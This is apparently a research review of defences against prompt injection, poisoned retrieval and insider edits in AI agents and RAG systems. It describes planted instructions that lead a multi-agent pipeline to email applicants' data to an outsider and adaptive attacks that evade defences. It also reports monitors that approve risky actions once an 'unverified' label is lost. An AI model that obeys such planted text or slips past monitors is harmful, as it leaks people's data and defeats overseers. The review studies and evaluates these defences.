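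The banking tests suggest that the label rules account for much of the drop in completed tasks. With the rules off, the split between planner and reader still stopped 239 of 240 attacks. Turning them on stopped all 231 attacks in that run, but task completion fell by 29 percentage points. With only 16 tasks, these percentages are uncertain by more than 20 points either way. An operator who turns the rules off also loses the protection against a changed address, which this benchmark rarely tests.

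*The LLMbda Calculus* also presents Randori, an agent that completed 75% of the banking tasks with its label rules on and let 2 of 432 attacks through. Randori practises on a simulated bank first, so it can correct mistakes in its program before any real text reaches it. It can also choose to trust a particular outside value, such as the payment details on a friend's website. An injection can't influence that choice, because Randori makes it before reading any real text. But if someone has altered the friend's website, the money goes to the wrong account. Without this option, the completion rate for a version using Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

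A pipeline can use outside text more safely if the model that reads it can only return a choice from a fixed list. If the model must sort a letter into one of n categories, an attacker who controls the letter controls at most log₂ n bits of what follows. With eight categories, that is 3 bits, which is enough to send the letter to the wrong department but not to supply a bank account number.

Using a stronger model also reduces the loss in task completion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 professional tasks with the label rules off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Planning a whole program before seeing any data is hard, and stronger models are better at it.

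Stronger models also need CaMeL less on standard attacks. In the same study, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every frontier model in a large test.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent searched a database, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

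The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text correctly, as data. But the coordinator then put the summary in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so its planner interpreted the planted instruction as a command and added a step that emailed the data out. The system in Chang and colleagues' Enron mailbox test had a similar weakness, because the agent that ran the code saw only another agent's request.

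The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

### ROPE: checking where each value came from

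Ma and colleagues designed ROPE to avoid planning everything in advance. The agent works normally and can read anything. ROPE waits until the agent is about to change something, such as by sending a payment, then checks the values that could do harm, such as the account number.

It accepts three origins for such values:

- the user's own request
- a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email from Alice's verified address
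- the user's own protected records, such as a bank's log of past payments

Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the request and picks a rule for each sensitive value. The router never sees outside text. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. For a rule m that restricts origins, the set of allowed values is

Allowed(m) = {v : v appears whole in a text from an origin that m accepts}

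"Whole" means that account 4471 doesn't match a trusted record containing 44719.

Suppose a staff member at the agency tells an agent to pay an applicant into her usual account. The router requires the account number to appear in the agency's payment records. If an uploaded letter claims that she has changed banks and gives a new number, ROPE blocks the payment because that number appears only in the letter. Rewording the letter makes no difference, because the check uses only the number and the trusted texts. An injection could still steer the agent to another account in the same records, so that it pays the wrong applicant.

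The tests used four older models, including GPT-4o mini. On AgentDyn, ROPE held the attack success rate to between 0.2% and 0.3%. When there was no attack, GPT-4o mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% with no defence. It completed 18.3% with DRIFT, the best of the other defences with a low attack success rate. DRIFT has a model judge whether each action fits the user's aim. Adaptive attacks raised DRIFT's failure rate on one model from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect on ROPE.

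The guarantee holds only if the platform identifies sources truthfully, attackers cannot write into the protected records, and the list of dangerous actions and values is complete. It also depends on the router. When Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the router instead of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini loosened too many rules, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding any router to loosen the default rules reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

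ROPE also blocks some legitimate requests. In one test, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which anyone could have altered, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after a refusal, 83 were of this kind. These refusals are reasonable because ROPE can't distinguish the electricity company's account number from a forged one in the same place.

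### CONTINUITY: keeping the link to the source

A value can pass a check and then change before the system acts on it. For example, a payment system might approve a transfer to a named merchant, and a later component might convert that name into a bank account number. If that component inserts the attacker's account, its signature on the result shows only which component made the change.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) requires signed evidence for every such step. Here, a trusted directory would have to certify that the account belongs to the merchant. A value from an untrusted document needs a signed release that names the source, the exact value, the field it may fill and the task. For example, a release could let the $150 on one invoice fill the amount field of one payment, if the amount is under a set maximum. The system then issues a single-use permit for that exact action. The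 component that carries out the action rechecks the permit immediately beforehand, in case someone has withdrawn the authority.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None caused a harmful action in the full system, while the best of six partial designs let 65.6% through. The full system also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 unclear ones for a decision. The checks and the final action together typically took about 7 milliseconds.

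Zheng and Yang ran their tests without a language model. They wrote the attacker's chosen action directly into each test, as if the injected text had already changed a model's output. This made the tests demanding, because the result didn't depend on a model resisting the attack. But they also chose the faults that the design had to catch, so the result of zero shows that the checks work as intended and can't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

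For this to work, operators have to trust the holders of the signing keys, the directory, the people who validate releases, and the checking code. Every route to an outside action must also pass through the final check. If an agent can make the same payment through a browser that skips that check, the signatures are useless. Zheng and Yang add that a trusted source can supply a false fact that passes every check.

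### False answers

None of these designs would stop the benefits assistant from telling the applicant that the income limit is $65,000. In CaMeL, the reader would find the figure in the planted passage, and the interpreter would correctly label its source and still show it to the applicant. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the design's three main gaps. OpenAI warns on its help page that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode.

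ROPE's failures show the same gap. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded in its main tests, 23 affected only the agent's reply, getting it to recommend a particular hotel. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to someone the user had asked the agent to contact. ROPE checked the recipient, but it can't check a message's wording when the user leaves that to the agent.

Supporters of limits reply that actions cause the most serious harm. The theft of a file can't be undone and a payment may be impossible to recover, but a person who receives a wrong answer can still check it before acting. This is a good argument for protecting agents that handle money or private files. It would apply to the benefits agency as soon as its assistant could change an applicant's bank details.

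But the assistant in the example only answers questions. It has no case files to leak and makes no payments, so it already lacks part of the lethal trifecta. CaMeL would have no outside action to check, and ROPE allows all reading. Limits on actions would also not restore the two children missing from a summary.

The harm comes from what the applicant does with the planted figure. If it is too high, she may waste an afternoon on a hopeless application. If it is too low, she may never apply, and the agency will have no record that anything went wrong. She could check the figure, but she asked the assistant because she didn't know it.

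The agency could treat a quoted limit as an action and apply ROPE's rule to it. Code would then block any figure that didn't appear on the agency's own page, much like the quotation checks described earlier. Ma and colleagues didn't test ROPE on answers, and the rule would suit figures and dates better than explanations.

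## Does a verified source make a text safe to use?

A rule that blocks any figure missing from the agency's own page works only if that page is right. If a staff member changed the limit there to $65,000 and signed the new version, the rule would allow $65,000 and block $15,000.

### Four things "verified" can mean

People who call a text verified may be making any of four claims about it.

| Claim | For the agency's income limit page | What can support it |
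|---|---|---|
| Origin | The benefits agency issued it | A signature |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed it since then | A signature or a stored hash |
| Truth | The limit really is $15,000 | Comparison with the law or other independent records |
| Authority | The assistant may act on what it says | A rule set by the operator |

A signature on an agency's page is evidence only of where the page came from and that it hasn't been altered. Even the evidence of origin depends on the agency keeping its signing key from being stolen. And even a genuine, accurate page has no authority to let an assistant search an applicant's email.

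More elaborate cryptography leaves the same gap. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which one agent proves to another that a number is under a limit without revealing the number, for example that an applicant's income is below $15,000. But the proof applies to whatever number was entered and doesn't show that it matches the payroll record. Gopalakrishna prefers to create the proof on the system that holds the record, so that no agent handles the number in between. Even without that, a proof is better than an agent's statement that it has verified something, because nobody can check the statement and an injected instruction could make a model write it.

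Models can also treat proof of where a text came from as proof that it is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had AI agents choose between two software packages. One publisher, using its own account and giving the agent no instructions, falsely claimed that work on the competing package had stopped. In one set of 72 trials, the agent chose that publisher's package every time. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69 trials, and in 36 replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

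Their remedy is to check whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about a given subject, which they call standing. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package dead. Similarly, the benefits assistant could trust a charity about the charity's opening hours but not about the agency's income limit. Software can apply this rule without knowing the true limit, although a language model first has to identify what each sentence is about. Removing only the sentences that failed the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check can't stop publishers from lying about themselves, so it would not catch the staff member who altered the agency's own page.

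### When the attacker has a valid key

The test of RAGShield's first version included 30 documents from simulated insiders with valid signing keys. Ten were ordinary false documents. The other 20 came from an adaptive attacker who knew how RAGShield worked, wrote text close to the genuine passages and added fake documents to support it.

Checking signatures made no difference to either attack. The ordinary insider succeeded on 8.0% of questions and the adaptive one on 11.0%, exactly as they did with no defence. Patil reduced both rates to zero by adding three checks that compare a new document's embedding with those already in the collection:

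- The contradiction check flags a document whose similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that it covers the same topic but makes different claims.
- The corroboration check flags a document with too few close neighbours.
- The magnitude check flags a document whose similarity to the average for its topic is below 0.70.

The simulated version of RobustRAG, which does not check signatures, also scored zero against both insiders, so the test gives no evidence that provenance stopped them.

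Patil then simulated an insider who changed a single number, such as 1788 to 1789, in each of 20 documents already in the collection. With every layer of RAGShield on, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The three extra checks run only on new documents, so they never examined the edited ones. They would probably have missed the changes anyway, because the average similarity between the original and edited passages was 0.9964.

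Patil recommends hash pinning, regular comparison with official sources, and new approval for every change. Pinning would expose a silent edit, but it would not stop an insider whose job includes approving new versions unless the agency also required a second person to approve them.

### Why RAGShield now compares numbers

The first version reported that the contradiction check had caught a change from $15,000 to $15,500. The current version reports that embedding checks miss such edits almost entirely, even when the figure changes by $50,000. The two statements can't both be right if only the number on the page changes.

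The first version's settings help explain the reversal. The contradiction check flags a document only if its similarity is at most 0.92. A page with one altered number scores above 0.99, so the check treats it as a near copy and does not flag it. The magnitude check looks for documents far from the rest of their topic, and one altered number barely changes the embedding. These checks could catch a newly written insider document with different wording as well as a different number. But the wording would be the main reason they flagged it, and they might also flag an honest new page on the same topic.

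The evidence for the $15,500 example was also limited. It was one of ten scenarios in which Patil compared the answers a model would give from poisoned and clean text. Patil did not run an automated test on a deployed system.

The current version compares the figures themselves. A program extracts each figure and what it refers to from a document, and stores both in a registry. When the system retrieves a passage, it compares the passage's figures with those from other sources. If a figure conflicts, the system replaces the passage with the most trusted one that gives the agreed value. The system also keeps a calendar of expected changes. If an agency raises its income limit only in January, a new limit that appeared in June would trigger an alert.

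Patil tested this on 2,742 real passages from the US tax authority, with 430 attacks that altered figures. None succeeded, while embedding-based defences let 82% through. Attackers who adapted always got past the extraction program when they spelled out the number, expressed it as a percentage of an earlier amount, or wrote it in a form such as "$15.5K". Across seven adaptive strategies, 30.9% of 139 attempts evaded detection.

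Comparing figures also shows only that sources agree, and Patil assumes that more than half of them are right. Agreement means little if the sources copied one another. If a charity, a newspaper and a city website all copied the income limit from one altered page, they would look like three independent confirmations. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave 12 models sets of five web pages that repeated a claim about a fictional subject. In each of 100 sets, the claim came from a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%.

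### When the word "unverified" disappears

A system can accurately record what nobody has checked, then lose that record when one agent passes work to another. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how this loss affects safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be risky without authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data, and 16 harmless ones. Each monitor received the same requests with four different notes about authorisation. The table shows how often four of the 11 monitors approved the risky requests.

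| Note to the monitor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim of authorisation | 24.3% | 75.1% | 39.5% | 77.0% |
| Claim marked "unverified" | 5.2% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 48.0% |
| Claim with no marking | 60.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Claim marked "verified" | 60.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

For Llama and Qwen, the figures are the average probability the model gave to approving. For the other two models, they are the share of repeated answers that were approvals.

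The unmarked claim did almost as well as the verified one, so these monitors treated a claim with no warning as if it were verified. Five of the 11 monitors responded clearly to the "unverified" marker. The other six tended to approve the risky requests even when the marker was visible.

Ordinary processing removed the unverified label even without an attacker. Models dropped it in 36–90% of cases when compressing notes for storage and in 10–13% when writing summaries. When Hu ran a chain with a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor, approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor.

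Changing the text did not reliably fix this. A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but risky approvals stayed at 43% to 48%. The summariser often moved the caveat to the end of the note, away from the claim it applied to. Hu also told monitors to reject any unverified authorisation. This instruction removed the effect of losing the marker in two Qwen models, increased it in a smaller one, and made Llama refuse many legitimate requests.

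Hu therefore recommends storing the status in a separate field attached to the claim, which the monitor would read before approving an action. Hu did not build such a system. The monitors were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may have lower approval rates.

Jiao and colleagues tested a separate field for the strength of evidence, not for authorisation. When they asked GPT-4o directly, it identified the weak source in 97 of 100 cases. But the next step presented the claim as established in 76 cases when it received only GPT-4o's written summary. Attaching GPT-4o's own label reduced that to 3. With correct labels from a stronger model, four cheaper models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

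The field preserved bad judgements as reliably as good ones. When a deliberately weak labeller wrongly marked sources as independent, the next models repeated the error in 159 of 164 cases. In the benefits office, a field recording that someone had verified the $65,000 limit would remain in every summary and make the false figure harder to question.

### Do models use provenance labels?

A label can reach the model intact and still have no effect. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six models as office assistants with long-term memory. Across 60 simulated sessions, each assistant read documents containing planted bank accounts, contact details and instructions, then handled requests that depended on them. The table shows the share of 150 planted items that led to a wrong action.

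| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. But when only untrusted entries were available for an action, Terra used them in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. In the benefits example, a label might be enough to make Llama use the agency's limit instead of a planted one, but not to stop it from using a planted note about an exemption that no other note mentions.

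Enforcement removed most of the difference between models. The software refused to act on an untrusted value until the user confirmed it, and Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. But the user had to answer one question for each legitimate outside fact the assistant relied on. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against the models that relied on labels alone.

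Motwani also found labels that failed in the opposite way from Hu's. When the software showed labels without enforcing them, it sometimes merged a user's own statement with an untrusted note and marked the result as untrusted. Careful models then asked the user to repeat details they had already given.

In other tests, models responded less to labels. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that models made no explicit use of provenance information in retrieved text, and that reversing every confidence score attached to the text had no effect on accuracy. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) reports a pilot with one small model in which adding five contradictory summaries to text with source labels reduced the number of correct answers from 45 to 32 out of 64. When software kept the summaries out, the number stayed at 45. Louck and colleagues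 also presented each package description as its publisher's own words. The agent said who had made the false claim, then relied on it in all 72 trials.

Part of the difference may come from the task. Motwani's models had to decide whether to move money or send data, and a warning about the source is obviously useful for those decisions. An assistant that only answers questions may give the same warning less weight. An operator can test a particular model for this, but an update may change the result, so there is good reason to enforce labels in software.

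### Citations that do not reproduce the answer

When an answer looks wrong, staff need to know which text it came from, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested how well this works on five datasets with 500 questions each. They asked models to list the sentences that supported an answer, then asked the question again with only those sentences. If the answer stayed the same, they counted the provenance as verifiable.

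On average, the listed sentences reproduced the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These averages give a failure rate of 26% to 47%, although Lin and colleagues describe roughly half of the provenance as unverifiable. A failure doesn't always mean the model chose irrelevant sentences, because it may have left out just one that it needed, but the reader still has to go back to the full document. For journalists who worked with Lin and colleagues on police records, the full collection ran to more than 1.5 million pages.

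The proposed repair, BLIP, searches for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives the same answer. It first cuts the text down quickly, then removes sentences one at a time until removing any other would change the answer. BLIP costs about as much as asking the original question. Testing one sentence at a time from the full text cost over 100 times as much as the original question and took more than two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens.

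BLIP can trace an answer to its source, but this doesn't show that the answer is true. If the assistant repeated the $65,000 limit from a planted passage, BLIP might correctly identify the single false sentence as the source. That would still help staff, who could check only that sentence against the law and look up who supplied it.

### What verification still offers

Supporters of verification can accept these findings and still argue that checking a text's origin is worthwhile, even if it doesn't prove the text is true. One benefit is that fewer people could carry out an attack. If the benefits agency admits only its own signed pages, someone who wants to plant a false limit needs a signing key or access to an approved account. That might leave a few dozen staff and contractors instead of everyone who can publish a web page.

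How much source verification reduces the risk of injection depends on which sources the pipeline's operator approves. Site operators wrote most of the injected instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl sample, so valid signatures from those sites would have covered the injections along with the rest of the page.

Verification also leaves a trail. Patil expresses its value against insiders with this formula:

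P = D + (1 − D) × F

Patil's measure of effective defence, P, combines D, the chance that content checks detect an insider's attack, with F, the chance that the audit trail identifies the source of an attack they miss. If D is 0.5 and F is 0.8, P is 0.9. But P counts attacks that investigators traced afterwards as well as attacks that the system stopped. In this example, half of the attacks would still get past the checks and could mislead applicants. Patil also gives no measured value for F.

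An insider might also try to alter the log. In Gopalakrishna's system, each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Investigators can then at least tell that someone has tampered with the log.

The best evidence for recall comes from Motwani, who withdrew every document with a planted item at the end of each run. No planted items remained in memory when the assistant's notes had source labels, but between 67% and 93% of the saved items remained without labels, because the notes did not record where they came from. The recall would also have removed some legitimate notes, since the labels assigned the same sources to everything the assistant noted from outside documents in one session. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate notes were lost.

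To judge how useful source verification is, operators would need incident reports that record how each false text got in. Checking origin would prevent most of the harm if most false texts came from strangers, but if most came through approved accounts, verification would mainly help operators trace the texts to their source and withdraw them.

A field trial could measure that second part. Testers with valid accounts would plant harmless false figures in two similar collections, one with source records and one without. The agency would then measure how long staff took to find each figure, how many test users received it before then, and how much good material the clean-up removed. Suppose 40 applicants a day ask about the income limit. If source records cut the time to discovery from 30 days to 10, 800 fewer people would get a wrong answer. If staff learn of the error only when an applicant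 complains, the records would speed up the clean-up but not the discovery, and far fewer people would benefit.

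## What restriction costs and gains compared with standard retrieval

Restricting an assistant to approved sources keeps strangers' text out of its answers, but it leaves some people without an answer. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how often it does each, and few studies measure both.

The table compares standard RAG with three ways of protecting it. Filtered RAG retrieves from a wide range of sources, then filters the passages or takes a vote. Verified-reference RAG retrieves only from checked sources. An action-limited system retrieves in the standard way but restricts what the model's output can do. Training has no column because operators can combine it with any of these designs. The ratings are judgements drawn from separate experiments, since nobody appears to have tested all four designs on the same questions and attacks.

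| | Standard RAG | Filtered RAG | Verified-reference RAG | Action-limited system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Depends on the model | Good, but some adaptive attacks succeed | Strong for the collection, no help with letters or email | Strong for actions, weak for replies |
| False passage | Weak | Good while honest passages outnumber false ones | Strong against outsiders | Weak |
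| Insider edit | Weak | Helps if other sources disagree | Weak at prevention, good at tracing | Weak for answers |
| Drift in a long run | Weak | Weak | Can recheck quoted facts | Can keep a few rules in code |
| Source drift | Weak | Can favour an outdated majority | Detects changed pages, misses outdated ones | Weak |
| Coverage | Wide | Wide, but can lose rare facts | Narrow | Wide for reading, narrower for tasks |
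| Freshness | Depends on how often it refetches | Similar, but new facts can lose the vote | Waits for approval | Similar, or worse with stored copies |
| Upkeep | Low | Moderate | High | High |

Filtered RAG may prevent more harm from an insider than verified-reference RAG. A signature check accepts a false limit that a staff member has signed, but a vote among sources that include charities and news sites could reject it if those sources haven't copied it. Natanzi and Tang list separation of duties, approval workflows and audit logs among the defences against insiders, and an operator can add these to any of the four designs.

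No design in the table does much to reduce drift during a long run, because retrieval controls what enters the context but has little effect on what a summary later drops. Checks in code can protect quoted figures and a few rules, but not other details that the applicant mentioned early on.

Guarding against source drift can make answers less current. Hash pinning reveals when a page has changed, but it can delay the use of a correct new limit until staff approve it, whereas standard RAG would use the new page as soon as it refetched it.

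Filtered RAG's upkeep is mostly computing, such as running the model once per passage. Verified references need people to choose sources and approve changes, and they sometimes need contracts. By April 2026, OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, had signed licensing deals with Wiley, Cochrane, a cancer network and two leading medical journal publishers, according to a product review also called *OpenEvidence*. Action-limited systems need someone to write rules for every tool and update them when the tools change.

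### Approved medical sites against the open web

The cleanest comparison of open and restricted retrieval comes from neurology. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested three assistants from Perplexity, an AI search company, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They asked each assistant 130 questions four times with access to the whole web and four times with access only to the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setting had produced it.

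| Assistant | Correct with the open web | Correct with two approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The two stronger assistants each gained about 8 points, nearly all of it from answers that would otherwise have been inaccurate. Their share of outright wrong answers barely changed. Sonar, the weakest, gave a wrong answer 11.7% of the time on the open web, and the restriction cut that by about a third.

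Nobody planted false pages in this test, so the gain came from keeping out ordinary weak sources such as blogs and general health sites. When Sonar cited at least one of these sources, its odds of a better rating halved. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro also did better with the restriction, but citing weak sources had no significant effect on its ratings, perhaps because a stronger model is better at judging mixed sources.

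The test favoured restriction because the questions came from the academy's own guidelines. The approved sites had an answer to every question, so the test couldn't show what happens when they don't. Masanneck and colleagues suggest testing the same questions with European guidelines as the only permitted source.

A collection can also be too small. In *Demo*, DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant on 20 questions about Long COVID, using collections of different sizes. It did better with a guideline plus three systematic reviews than with the guideline alone, the guideline's 110 references, or PubMed, a database of tens of millions of medical citations. With PubMed, the assistant endorsed exercise training that Long COVID specialists warn may worsen symptoms. It had relied on a review that extrapolated from other diseases.

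However, a language model judged the answers, and the margins were small. The top collection won 57.5% to 65% of its overall comparisons. With 20 questions, 65% is 13 wins, and coin flips would produce at least 13 wins about 13% of the time. DiGiacomo and colleagues also excluded open web search from the overall ranking because their scoring needed the retrieved passages.

Comparisons between commercial products have produced opposite results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors compare anonymous answers to 620 real questions from other doctors. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The difference was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points.

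Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence supplied those questions, sent out the surveys, and paid the doctors. Spichak also describes an earlier study in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that slightly older general models beat OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and called for a retraction. Oermann stands by the study.

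Even without the dispute, neither study could isolate the effect of restriction, because the products differ in their models, instructions and layout as well as their sources. A fair test has to keep the assistant the same and change only what it may read, as Masanneck and colleagues did. Such tests also need repeating, because results can change over time. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* compares chatbots' answers to the same medical questions in 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT's answers improved, but Perplexity's got worse, even though it cited sources.

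### Vetted legal collections still produce false answers

Legal research companies closely control their collections, but their AI tools still produce hallucinations (invented or unsupported content). *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised legal tools. The finding became well known because vendors had presented retrieval from trusted collections as a way to avoid hallucinations.

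A later study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight systems that answered from either the EU's data protection law or Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the law, 8% to 48% of answers still contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The best system, which used GPT-5, made such claims in 8% of answers on the civil code and 20% on the data protection law. The worst used the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

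An unsupported claim can still be true, so these rates overstate how often the answers were false. Das and colleagues also report figures for answers with contradicted claims, but some are higher than the totals that should include them. For the best system on the civil code, they report 16.6% for contradictions and 8.3% for all hallucinations, which can't both be right if they count the same things.

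Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested three systems on a task much closer to the benefits example. They put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws to two commercial tools and to STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped build. The answer key came from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers compile each year.

| System | Correct answers | Share of existing laws found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
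|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Standard RAG, from an earlier study | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

The LexisNexis tool missed most of the laws. Westlaw's answered "yes" too often, and its limit of 300 characters per query forced Afane and colleagues to cut the background from their questions. STARA did better partly because it keeps each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and parent sections. A tool that splits statutes into ordinary passages can lose an exception a few sections away.

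These studies show that an operator can't assume answers are accurate just because their sources are trustworthy. They don't establish which part of the system causes the errors. None of them tested the open web, so they don't show that it would give better legal answers.

### Errors of retrieval, reading and coverage

A retrieval error occurs when the collection contains the right passage but the system doesn't fetch it. Restriction usually reduces these errors because there are fewer other passages to fetch instead, but it doesn't eliminate them. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) searched a single 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer using embeddings, keywords and a reranker. The top five passages contained the relevant text only 92% of the time.

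The choice of search method can greatly affect how often a model hallucinates, even in a small collection. In tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of answers on the data protection law with keyword search and 36% with embedding search. On the civil code, the rates were 8% and 22%.

A reading error occurs when the model receives the right passage but misinterprets it or adds claims the passage doesn't support. Restriction does less to prevent these errors. In one example from Afane and colleagues, Westlaw's tool gave the false answer that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, citing sections on other matters. A lawyer could have confirmed that every cited section existed without discovering the error. Systems that search the open web make the same mistake. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a Washington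 University in St. Louis study that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI search summaries.

Vollmer and colleagues measured how much access to the guideline helps a model. Hallucinated content appeared in 42% of answers when the models had no retrieval and 4% when they could search the guideline. Accuracy rose most in the weaker models. The doctors who rated the answers could tell which ones used the guideline 98.5% of the time, so these figures come from an automated judge that wasn't told. Because the comparison was with no retrieval, the drop in hallucinations shows the value of having the guideline but doesn't measure the value of excluding other sources.

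Missing coverage means no passage in the collection contains the answer. Restriction makes this worse, and better search or a better model can't fix it. For example, the Department of Labor's survey listed ten states with programmes or laws that let unemployed people start a business while they collect benefits. STARA found nine of them and five more that the lawyers behind the survey had missed, including active programmes in Maryland and Vermont.

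An assistant restricted to that survey would have told people in both states that no such programme existed. The survey is official, takes a team of lawyers more than six months to produce, and would pass any check of its origin. After Afane and colleagues corrected the answer key for gaps like these, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They corrected answers only for questions that STARA had apparently got wrong, so the other tools' scores might also rise with the same treatment.

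Most tests of restricted systems can't show when the permitted sources lack needed information. Vollmer and colleagues, for example, took the questions and the correct answers from the March 2021 edition of the guideline, then gave the models the same edition in 2026. If doctors had changed their practice in those five years, an outdated answer would have counted as correct.

### Chatbots that search the news

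News is a harder case, because the false stories are new and some of the people who write them want chatbots to repeat them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

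The averages combine very different rates for individual chatbots. In August 2025 the rate was 57% for Inflection's chatbot and 47% for Perplexity's, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Gemini's had risen from 7% to 17%, while Claude's hadn't changed. All of these companies had access to much the same web, so how a system selects and judges sources seems to matter a lot.

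In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did. NPR counted a search as a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. The chatbots, stories and scoring differed from those in the earlier audits, so the better result doesn't prove that chatbots improved between January and July.

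Restricting these chatbots to approved outlets might help. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to correct a story than when it succeeded, so those sites may have misled it. But a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, finds more errors on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. On such topics, blocking the questionable sites could leave the chatbot with nothing to use, and it would then give no answer instead of a false one.

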